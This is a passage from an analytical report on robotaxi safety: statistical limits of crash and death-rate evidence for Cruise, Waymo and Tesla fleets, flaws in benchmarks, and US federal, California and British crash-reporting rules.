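All four companies had rivals, so their decisions don't show what a robotaxi company does without competition. The sample is also skewed, because crashes, recalls and investigations made these decisions public. A company that faced the same pressure and quietly delayed its launch would leave little public record.

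The cases count against the simplest theory, that close competition makes every company drop its safeguards. In the months before the Tempe crash, Uber cut back to one operator per car while Cruise kept two. In 2025, Waymo refused to pause service during school hours although it led the industry by a wide margin. Uber's and Tesla's decisions fit better with the idea that companies that are behind take more risks, but two cases chosen after the fact are weak support for it.

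Zoox offers the most useful comparison because its approach changed while Waymo remained ahead of it. Zoox certified its own vehicle in 2022, then asked for permission after NHTSA challenged the certification. Tesla likewise kept a driver in its cars in California, which required a permit to remove one, and launched the Cybercab in Texas.

The safeguards companies kept therefore seem to have depended more on what regulators demanded than on how many rivals the companies had or how close those rivals were. Competition may still explain why companies so often wanted to drop safeguards. To establish that, investigators would need schedules, budgets and messages from the time of each decision. Records close to this are public only for Uber.

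### The argument from rivalry with China

Companies and officials also cite competition between countries as a reason for lighter rules. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the United States was in a race with China when he announced a new federal policy on autonomous vehicles that included looser crash reporting in April 2025. Executives from Waymo and Tesla made a similar case to the Senate in February 2026 when they asked for national rules. Proponents argue that Chinese companies such as Baidu already run large robotaxi fleets, and that whichever country expands first will gain driving data, lower costs and influence over international standards.

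Safety groups dispute this. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer groups and insurers, has long argued that other countries are proceeding more cautiously than the United States. China itself requires companies to get permits for testing and commercial service, and it tightened its driver-assistance rules in 2025 after a fatal crash. School Bus Fleet reported that when Duffy defended one federal rollback as a way to boost competitiveness, safety advocates replied that it would compromise public safety and accountability.

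A US Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 bars automated driving software with close ties to China from new cars, starting with the 2027 model year. American companies therefore do not need lighter safety rules to keep Chinese robotaxis out of the US market. They compete with Chinese companies mainly for customers in other countries, where regulators may want evidence of safety before they admit any company's cars.

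The argument is also much stronger for some rules than for others. A brake pedal requirement can keep a driverless vehicle off the market for years without making it safer, so removing the requirement could help American companies at little risk. Crash reporting hardly delays a launch, so weakening it would spare companies some paperwork and embarrassment but do little to help them catch up with Baidu.

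## How to measure whether a driverless fleet is safe

The evidence a robotaxi company offers is usually a crash rate, the number of crashes its cars have had divided by the miles they have driven. That rate means little without a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in comparable conditions, and the benchmark is the harder of the two to establish. In San Francisco, the choice of benchmark alone could make Cruise's cars look far more dangerous than human drivers or slightly safer. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gathered these rates for the city from company, state and federal records:

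| Drivers in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 139.0 million | 15.5 |
| Ride-hail drivers, larger study fleet | 5.4 million | 36.2 |
| Ride-hail drivers, smaller study fleet | 0.4 million | 50.5 |
| AVs with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 1.0 million | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 0.5 million | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless deployment | 0.3 million | 63.9 |

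Cruise's two driverless services together had about 60 crashes per million miles, roughly four times the rate for Uber drivers. But Cruise's rate was slightly lower than the benchmark it adopted, which was 64.9 and came from a study of ride-hail drivers in the same city. The two human rates differ mostly because the sources count different things as crashes. The Uber figure relies on reports from drivers and the company, which probably leave out many small bumps, while researchers in the ride-hail study put instruments in the cars to detect them.

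### What a crash count leaves out

**Unreported crashes.** Federal researchers estimate that drivers don't report about 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, according to Waymo's online safety data page. Robotaxi companies report far more of their crashes, because federal rules require them to and the cars' sensors register even light contact. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which auto insurers fund, tried to correct for this difference. Its researchers read 736 robotaxi crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary person would probably have reported only 22 percent of the crashes to the police.

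In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure instead of the 3.3 figure makes its robotaxis look about 1.8 times as crash-prone as they are.

Crash rates vary by place and road type, and they are higher on dense streets. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company could lower its overall crash rate just by moving cars to Phoenix.

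*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, found that another road user had made an error in nearly every collision, including all eight of the most severe. Such results are why companies like to report fault. But good drivers also avoid crashes that would have been someone else's fault, and a count of only the crashes a robotaxi caused might have left out the October 2 crash, since the police put most of the blame on the Nissan's driver.

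**Severity.** A crash count includes October 2 as one serious-injury crash. The count would have been the same without the dragging if the first impact alone would have seriously injured the pedestrian.

A company may update its cars' software every few weeks, and each update can change how the cars drive. Waymo pools the data from all its software versions because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Pooling is a sensible way to judge the fleet's record so far, but it can hide a fault in the latest release, such as the one that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses in 2025.

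### What a record without deaths can show

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure. Suppose a fleet has a constant death rate of λ per mile and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is then

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent and solve for λ:

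λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a record this clean would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper limit.

Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles by October 2023 without killing anyone. That record couldn't rule out a rate as high as 60 deaths per 100 million miles (three divided by five million), about fifty times the US rate for human drivers, though Cruise's cars were very unlikely to have been that dangerous. Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, made a similar point to San Francisco's transportation authority on October 24, the day the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. He compared declaring victory at five million miles to collecting a medal after the first mile of a marathon, and said that proving safety would take more than 100 million miles.

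In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to ask whether companies could prove their cars safe by test-driving them. They also asked how many miles it would take to estimate a rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence. That takes enough miles to record about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, whatever the event is. The table applies their formulas to the rates they used for human drivers.

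| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it | Miles needed to estimate it within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before launch, at least for deaths. They considered it more feasible for injuries and crashes.

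By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about the first of those distances. If nobody had died in a crash involving these cars, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in the RAND report. That would show that Waymo's cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers, but not that they were safer.

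However, the zero-event formula no longer applies. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. The sequence resembles the first part of the Cruise crash. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to bring the upper limit down to the human rate. With two deaths, it would need about 580 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

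The safer a fleet is, the fewer miles it takes to show that it is safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's method, this would take around 5 billion miles for a fleet that is 20 percent safer. A fleet that is 80 percent safer would have close to a 90 percent chance of showing it within 580 million miles. Both figures use the national death rate, which includes rural roads and freeways, so a fair test for city robotaxis would need a different benchmark.

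Some safety researchers think RAND set up the problem too strictly, because nobody launches a car knowing only its mileage. One of them argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that driving should add to whatever confidence engineers already had. Suppose they think a fleet is equally likely to have half the human death rate or five times it. Five million miles without a death raises the probability of the lower rate from 50 to 57 percent. If they were already 90 percent sure of the lower rate, the probability rises to 92 percent. This method is more realistic, but it gives Cruise's five million miles hardly any more weight. The researcher concedes that the result depends heavily on how confident the engineers were to begin with.

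### Cruise's comparison with ride-hail drivers

In the spring of 2023, Cruise announced that in their first million driverless miles its cars had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment. It also claimed 73 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, and 92 percent fewer in which its car was the main contributor.

The human crash rate came from a study of San Francisco ride-hail drivers between 2016 and 2018, covering 5.6 million miles on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) led the study, working with Virginia Tech and General Motors. UMTRI (2023) had a good reason for doing the study, because national datasets contain only crashes reported to police and can't be used to calculate a crash rate for dense city driving. However, General Motors and Cruise supported the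 research, and a General Motors subsidiary owned most of the cars.

Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* states that Cruise also developed the statistical model behind the 64.9 figure. The instruments in both fleets missed some crashes, so the team combined the data with this model to estimate how many. The resulting rate is well above what either fleet recorded directly. Correcting for missed crashes is reasonable, but Cruise had the most to gain from a high human crash rate.

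The claim about contribution was even weaker, because Cruise assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half their crashes, but reviewed each of its own collisions and decided which were the Cruise car's fault. The injury claim was based on very few events. Against Cruise's later benchmark of 11.8 such crashes per million miles, a 73 percent reduction means about three collisions. A 95 percent interval around three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could have been from about 25 to 95 percent.

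Cruise listed 36 collisions in that first million miles. That would be 45 percent fewer than human drivers had under the finished benchmark, a smaller advantage than the 54 percent Cruise had announced using an earlier, rougher estimate. Five of the 36 involved pedestrians, cyclists or similar road users, and in all five the person had touched a stationary Cruise car. The company presented this as reassuring, but it also meant that the record contained no information about how a moving Cruise car behaved after hitting a person.

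### Waymo's studies and the outside checks

Waymo's evidence is much better, mainly because its fleet has driven much farther. Its researchers compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with police-reported human crashes in the same cities, after adjusting for unreported injury crashes. Kusano (2023) reports 0.6 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 80 percent. Another abstract of the study, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, gives a rate of 0.41 and a reduction of 85 percent. At that mileage, the two rates differ by roughly one crash, so classifying a single crash differently can noticeably change the result in a sample this small.

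A peer-reviewed follow-up in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo's data page now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
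| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury result does not depend much on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to 74 percent. The serious-injury figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the zero-event formula, their true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

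The insurance institute's study is the best outside check. It found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. The overall reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed 4 percent more often than human drivers, though the sample there was small.

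Waymo's page, by contrast, shows a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco. The figures differ partly because Waymo's covers injuries and the institute's covers all reportable crashes. Waymo also adjusts each city's benchmark to match the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and busy neighborhoods have more crashes. The adjustment is defensible, since a robotaxi that drives mostly downtown shouldn't be compared with a commuter in the suburbs. But outsiders should be able to see how much of the 90 percent comes from the adjustment, and Waymo publishes the data they would need.

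The institute repeated the analysis but not the data collection, because it still had to rely on Waymo's crash reports and voluntary mileage figures. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* has the same limit, since it relies on federal crash reports that Waymo wrote. It covers 78 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers, according to those reports.

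Insurance claims are another source of evidence, because injured people and other drivers have a financial reason to file them. The reinsurance company Swiss Re led a peer-reviewed study with Waymo that compared liability claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims and no bodily injury claims. Waymo says on its website that this "completely eliminated" bodily injury claims, but 3.8 million miles is too few to show that. In a follow-up study over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment.

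Three of the first study's six authors also wrote Waymo's own crash study, so Swiss Re's involvement doesn't make it independent. Claims also arrive late, and they depend on who decides to file and whether the company settles privately. Claims data would still be a useful check on any fleet whose insurer published it.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. It covers every company that files federal reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

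### Measures that need fewer miles

If crashes are too rare to judge a fleet quickly, companies and regulators can count a more common event. If an event happens once every thousand miles, a fleet needs to drive only about 96,000 miles to estimate its rate within 20 percent. It is harder to show that the event predicts crashes.

Disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control, were the usual measure while companies were still testing. The several-hundredfold gap between Uber and Waymo before the Tempe crash was large enough to be informative. Smaller gaps may not be, because a company can improve its figure by driving on easy roads or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which makes testing more dangerous. The measure is also unavailable once a company removes its safety drivers. The nearest replacement is how often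 cars request remote assistance, but a company can lower that number too, by raising the threshold at which its cars request help.

Near misses, such as hard braking or passing very close to a pedestrian, can reveal a risky driving style before anyone is hurt. But every company can set its own threshold for a near miss, and a car that never detects a pedestrian may not record the near miss.

Traffic violations are easier to define, but citations capture only some of them, as with Waymo and the school buses. A count from the cars' own recordings also needs to be divided by the number of times the cars could have committed the violation. A robotaxi rarely meets a stopped school bus, so dividing illegal passes by total miles instead of by buses met would make the failure rate look close to zero.

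Simulation can produce many rare events. *TeraSim* (2025) placed an open-source driving program, Autoware Universe, in simulated traffic for about 6,000 test runs and estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The method can expose bad planning software without endangering anyone. But the simulator gave the program the true position of every surrounding object. Cruise's software failed on October 2 because it had the pedestrian's position wrong, an error that a test like this would have missed.

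### Safety cases

Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. For example, a company might claim that its car will not move while a person is underneath. To support this, it would have to show that the car detects contact, locates the person, and stays stopped when there is doubt. Each of those claims needs its own tests or analysis, and a reader can see which ones have none.

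The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, issued in 2020. It guides companies on the hazards and evidence a safety case should cover but does not set a maximum crash rate. Koopman originated the standard (Embedded Online Conference, *Philip Koopman*), so he is not a neutral judge of its value.

Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether software is ready for release, then uses crash statistics to check that the process works. This division makes sense because the statistics arrive too late to protect anyone from a new release. Waymo's standard for release is the "absence of unreasonable risk," a common phrase in automotive safety. Koopman compares this to calling food acceptable because it contains no poison. He thinks the standard is too low, since in practice it means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall.

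The more practical weakness is that the company writes the safety case and chooses the evidence for it. If its engineers never think of a hazard, the case can look complete without it. An outside assessor with access to the tests would help, but the public usually sees a summary at most.

### When a good average is not enough

Koopman (2024), in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that even a perfectly measured average is not enough, because a fleet should also avoid negligent driving and should not shift risk unfairly from one group to another. Suppose human drivers on some set of streets injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis would injure 30 of each. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian injuries would rise from 20 to 30, even though pedestrians get none of the benefit of the ride.

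The reply is that total harm is what matters. Rejecting that fleet would mean accepting 40 more injuries a year, and injuries to people in cars count as much as any others. This is a strong argument against banning a fleet that is much safer overall, but a poor one for leaving a known fault in place. Cruise could have made its cars stay still when a person was underneath, with almost no effect on how well they prevented ordinary crashes. Total harm is the right guide when fixing one danger creates another, as when a car brakes at every doubtful object and gets hit from behind.

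Waymo's figures offer little evidence that its own fleet has shifted risk onto vulnerable road users. It reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists, so these groups have gained at least as much as everyone else.

Negligent driving should be judged separately from a fleet's average safety record. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the California DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after its cars had trouble in construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it did not contradict the DMV or give Waymo a defense. The order is also consistent with how society treats human drivers, since a police officer who sees someone speed through a work zone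 does not consider whether that driver's lifetime average is good.

Koopman (2024) hypothesizes that people will judge each robotaxi crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. If he is right, a company with an excellent average safety record can still lose its license to operate over one crash that any attentive person would have prevented, such as the dragging.

### What would have caught the Cruise defect

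Crash rates would not have revealed the fault in Cruise's software before it injured someone. Cruise estimated that a similar collision would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so the fleet would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Insurance claims have the same problem and arrive later. Disengagements would not have revealed the fault either, because a safety driver who felt an impact would normally keep the car stopped, and nobody would have learned what the software would have done next.

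Near misses and traffic violations might have raised concern about how the cars approached pedestrians, which was a weakness on October 2, but they were unrelated to what the car did after an impact.

A more specific measure could have helped, such as recording after each collision whether the software correctly identified where the car had been hit and whether the car moved before a person had checked. Cruise had 36 collisions in its first million miles. If it kept colliding at that rate, it had around 180 cases to examine by October 2023, many of them harmless taps. Most would have involved other vehicles, so they might not have revealed that the software could lose track of a person lying close to the car. They could still have shown how often the software misjudged an impact or the car drove off too soon.

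Cruise's rules let a car pull over after a side impact with a presumed pedestrian. Anyone reviewing that rule for a safety case would have had reason to ask what the car would do if its software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. The most direct check would have been to place a dummy low against the front of a car on a closed track, which required no public miles.

### Why there is no common measure

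Each company prefers the comparison that suits it. Cruise compared itself with ride-hail drivers and urged the rest of the industry to adopt a similar standard. Waymo compares itself with all drivers in the areas where it operates, and says there is no public data for a comparison with ride-hail drivers across a range of outcomes. Companies with small fleets also have a reason not to publish their mileage, because it would reveal how little they have driven and make a few early crashes look like a high rate.

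Judging fleets by a single number would also encourage companies to improve that number, even in ways that don't make their cars safer. If regulators used injury crashes per mile, a company could improve its score by adding easy miles. It could also block more fire engines without hurting its score, because delaying a fire engine is not a crash. The measure would therefore have missed San Francisco's main complaint about Cruise.

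The proposal furthest along standardizes how studies compare crash rates. Researchers, including Waymo's, wrote a checklist called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which is being developed into an international standard. Studies that follow it match the roads, the definition of a crash and the units, and report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Miles per crash can mislead because the same increase can mean different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the number of crashes over a given distance, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter.

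RAVE would make it harder to repeat Cruise's early comparison, but it can't help where a company publishes no mileage, and it covers only crashes that have already happened. The insurance institute wants a better national data system for that reason, and says the current one can't monitor a large expansion. The readiness measures San Francisco requested in 2023 would have covered blocked streets as well as crashes. UL 4600 addresses hazards that no fleet has yet driven far enough to encounter.

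These proposals address different questions, so a regulator could reasonably adopt several. The easiest first step would be to have companies report mileage by city, road type and software version. Outsiders could then check every company's crash rate the way the insurance institute checked Waymo's.

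## What companies must report and what outsiders can see

Outsiders need a company's mileage to calculate its crash rate, and they depend on the company for both the mileage and most of the crash record. Robotaxi companies write their own reports to NHTSA, and the public sees only the parts that the companies do not claim as confidential. Since October 2023, NHTSA has given companies more time to report and asked for fewer reports, while California has asked for more.

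### How a report reaches the public

NHTSA defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A car that touches nothing also counts as involved if its braking, steering or other behavior contributed to someone else's collision. The agency wanted a definition that left companies few judgment calls, but the company still has to decide whether its car contributed.

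An employee then fills in a web form. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* assumes each report takes two hours of work: an hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information systems manager. The form has a set field for how the car was moving before the crash, but anything it did afterward goes in the narrative, so readers rely on the writer to know about it and mention it.

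Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. They must put brackets around the confidential words in the narrative and send NHTSA a justification. The form automatically removes the bracketed text from the public version, so a claim takes effect before the agency has judged it. NHTSA also says federal law bars it from giving the hidden text to state governments.

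NHTSA checks reports against police records, news stories and complaints, and can investigate further. Several commenters asked it to require independent verification. It declined in its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), arguing that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. That is a good reason to accept the first report without verification, but the report could still be verified afterward. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year on automated vehicles, or 15 a day, and it cannot investigate them all.

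The form does not require companies to submit video. NHTSA learned of the dragging on October 3 because it had asked Cruise for the recording and someone watched it to the end.

### What changed in June 2025

| | October 2023 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or a pedestrian struck | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days, with no routine update |
| Tow-away or airbag, automated vehicle | Five days | Five days |
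| Lesser crashes of automated vehicles | All, monthly | Monthly, but not if another vehicle hit the AV and damage was $1,000 or less |
| A month without crashes | Report confirming this | No report |
| Maximum daily penalty | $26,315 | $27,874 |

Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, and made errors more likely. NHTSA agreed that the burden was too high, since its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. It added that most companies contact the agency directly after a particularly notable crash. Such contact helps only if the company volunteers the important facts. Cruise briefed NHTSA the morning after its crash but did not mention the dragging.

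Under the current deadline, Cruise's first report would have been due on October 7, the day after Forbes revealed the dragging. The extra days might have made it harder to leave the dragging out, but Cruise also omitted it from its ten-day report, which it filed after the Forbes story. NHTSA has since abolished that second report. Companies now have to update their accounts only when they receive materially new or different information, which might not have covered the dragging, because Cruise's leaders had known about it since the first morning. Under the order, companies should also contact the agency about errors as soon as possible, but this relies on them to admit the errors.

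The $1,000 threshold mostly removes minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi. NHTSA considers these less likely to reveal a defect, and it still receives reports of any that injure someone badly enough to need hospital treatment. The change seems reasonable for finding defects, but it means a company's crash counts from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable.

The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve another three years of reporting, and it left the requirements unchanged after reading 14 public comments. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory incident reporting "essential." NHTSA rejected a request from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers, for a deadline of five business days instead of five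 calendar days. It also rejected other commenters' requests for reports on near misses. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to withdraw.

### Tesla's hidden narratives

For most of the first year of its robotaxi service, Tesla marked every crash narrative as entirely confidential. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that no other operator of automated vehicles did this. Waymo, Zoox and others published detailed accounts of their crashes. Tesla argued that disclosure would harm it financially. NHTSA instructs companies to limit such claims to specific information, but Tesla's blanket redactions remained in the public database for months.

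Outsiders had to rely on the fixed fields in crash reports. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a February Electrek article, which found that Tesla had revised an earlier crash report, without announcing the change, to show that someone went to the hospital. Readers of the report could not see what had happened in the crash.

Tesla released all 17 narratives in May 2026. Withholding them had made its record look worse, because they were mostly favorable to the company. In many of the crashes, inattentive human drivers had hit Tesla's cars, which is also the usual pattern in Waymo's reports.

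The narratives also showed, as the set fields had not, that a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely in two of the crashes. One car went over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Tesla left the narratives visible in its next four reports, which Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes. In one, a remote operator trying to free a car from a dead-end street in Houston hit a tree stump at 2 mph. In another, according to the narrative, the Tesla had stopped behind an SUV that then reversed into it, but the report lists the Tesla's own movement before the crash as "Backing." Nobody outside NHTSA could have noticed this contradiction if Tesla had hidden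 the narrative.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because crash reports omit the interventions that went well. The three crashes show that Tesla's staff have driven cars remotely, but they can't show how risky the practice is because Tesla does not disclose how often it happens. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the car but do not drive it. Its one exception, a tool for moving a stuck car at 2 mph, had never been used outside training.

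Tesla was still publishing its narratives in July 2026, but NHTSA's order does not prevent it from redacting them again. In March 2026, after NHTSA requested data on eight reported crashes, Tesla also asked the agency to withhold the material it had marked as confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). The public may therefore see a company's first account of a crash but not its answers to investigators' questions about that account.

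NHTSA always receives the full text, so redaction would not have hidden the dragging from the agency. Redaction matters because it hides the narrative from firefighters, witnesses and the injured person's lawyers, who are often the only people outside the company who could recognize that it is incomplete.

### Why the counts cannot yield rates

By July 2026, Tesla had filed 22 crash reports on its robotaxis. The reports contain no mileage, so they are not enough to calculate a crash rate. The rate would be 22 crashes per million miles if the cars had driven a million miles, but 88 if they had driven 250,000. Electrek therefore needed a mileage figure from another source for its February headline, reproduced on DSHR's Blog, that Tesla's cars were doing four times worse than human drivers.

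Commenters asked NHTSA to collect total mileage. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies, and that it can request mileage when it investigates. A single report can reveal a defect, and the danger of a Cruise car dragging a person was clear without mileage data. But if reports about one company double, the agency can't tell from them whether the software has become worse or the fleet is driving twice as far. It has to open an inquiry to find out, even if the only change is that the fleet is driving more.

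NHTSA's other objection is the burden on companies. It estimates that the whole reporting program takes roughly 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year and costs them about $2.4 million in labor. That is about $250 per report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Texas's transportation department questioned the estimates, but even several times that amount would be small for companies that can afford robotaxi fleets. Robotaxis also record their own mileage. NHTSA had Cruise report its miles by zip code under the 2024 settlement, so the agency evidently thought a company it distrusted could manage the task.

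### California's rules on stalled cars and citations

Federal crash reports don't cover robotaxis that stop in traffic, which was San Francisco's main complaint. California's regulators have since tried to fill this gap.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defined a "stoppage event" as one in which a car has stopped and cannot proceed without outside help. If the stop lasts two minutes or more, the company must report the time and place, whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a crosswalk, a transit vehicle or emergency crews, and how long staff took to arrive. Companies must include stops of 30 seconds or more in fleet-wide totals. They must also report each citation, collision and complaint individually instead of giving a quarterly count. The full requirements took effect in April 2025 and also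 apply to free pilot services once a company provides more than 300 trips in a quarter.

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the stops that required someone to retrieve the car. They pointed out that the DMV requires a car to seek a minimal risk condition when something goes wrong, so a stop may mean the car is working properly. San Francisco thought reports on every request for remote assistance could be useful. A stopped car delays a bus stuck behind it even when the car is working properly. The commission's two-minute threshold will capture most of the disruptive stops without requiring a report each time a car briefly asks for help.

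San Francisco also wanted companies to report monthly and precise locations to be made public. The commission chose quarterly reports, due a month after the quarter ends, so it may not learn of a stop on January 1 until May 1. It postponed a decision on what companies can keep confidential. Waymo and the industry's trade association worried that the public would misread data on routine stops. The commission called this concern premature because it had not yet decided what to publish. The city has therefore secured better data for the commission, but has no guarantee yet that city officials can see it.

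The California Public Utilities Commission requires companies to send it an unredacted copy of each collision report when they file it with NHTSA. This gives California the narratives that NHTSA can't share with it. The commission noted in 2024 that the federal order required some reports within a day. NHTSA extended that deadline to five days in 2025, which also delayed California's copies. The copies repeat any omissions in the originals. Under this rule, on October 3 the commission would have received Cruise's one-day report, which did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

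The DMV's rule was weaker in 2023. After a crash in commercial service, a company had to file only the general form that any driver uses, which does not include a detailed narrative.

The DMV published drafts of revised regulations in 2025 that would replace its annual disengagement reports with regular reports on mileage, immobilized cars, hard braking and system failures. The new reports would cover commercial service as well as testing. The department could use the mileage and immobilization figures to calculate how often each fleet's cars get stuck. A separate 2024 state law deals with traffic violations by driverless cars, which police had been unable to cite in the usual way. Since July 2026, officers can issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which it has to pass on to the DMV. The department still doesn't learn about violations that no officer sees.

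Companies would prefer one set of rules. NHTSA agrees and says its policy aims to replace "an onerous patchwork" of state requirements. A single set would save the effort wasted on duplicate forms, but the federal order does not cover stalled cars or mileage, so if it replaced California's current rules, nobody would collect that information.

### Federal rules still in preparation

Most federal changes since the crash remain proposals. By March 2026, NHTSA had finalized only one rule related to automated driving, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It also withdrew AV STEP, a program it had proposed in January 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The voluntary program would have placed participating companies under closer federal oversight, including independent assessments and regular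 reporting of operating data, but a company that wanted to hide problems could have declined to join.

The administration is developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A related entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes repeatable driving tests and metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes." NHTSA would probably need mileage data to track outcomes across fleets, but it has so far declined to collect it.

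Congress has considered numerous bills that could create a national framework. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) links this effort to the renewal of the country's surface transportation law. Ogozalek's *Graves* (2026) reports that the House had not voted on the renewal by mid-July 2026 and that the chair of its transportation committee expected no floor vote before the end of the August recess.

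### Britain: prosecuting false or missing information

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information it must provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offense is connected to a death or serious injury. Each company must nominate a person responsible for its information, who can also be prosecuted. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how readily prosecutors will bring charges.

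American prosecutors charged Cruise under a general law against falsifying records, which required them to allege intent. Under the British offense, prosecutors do not have to prove that a company meant to deceive, but a company that took reasonable precautions has a defense. The British rule would have suited the Cruise case, because several people edited a report and each could plausibly blame someone else for the omission.

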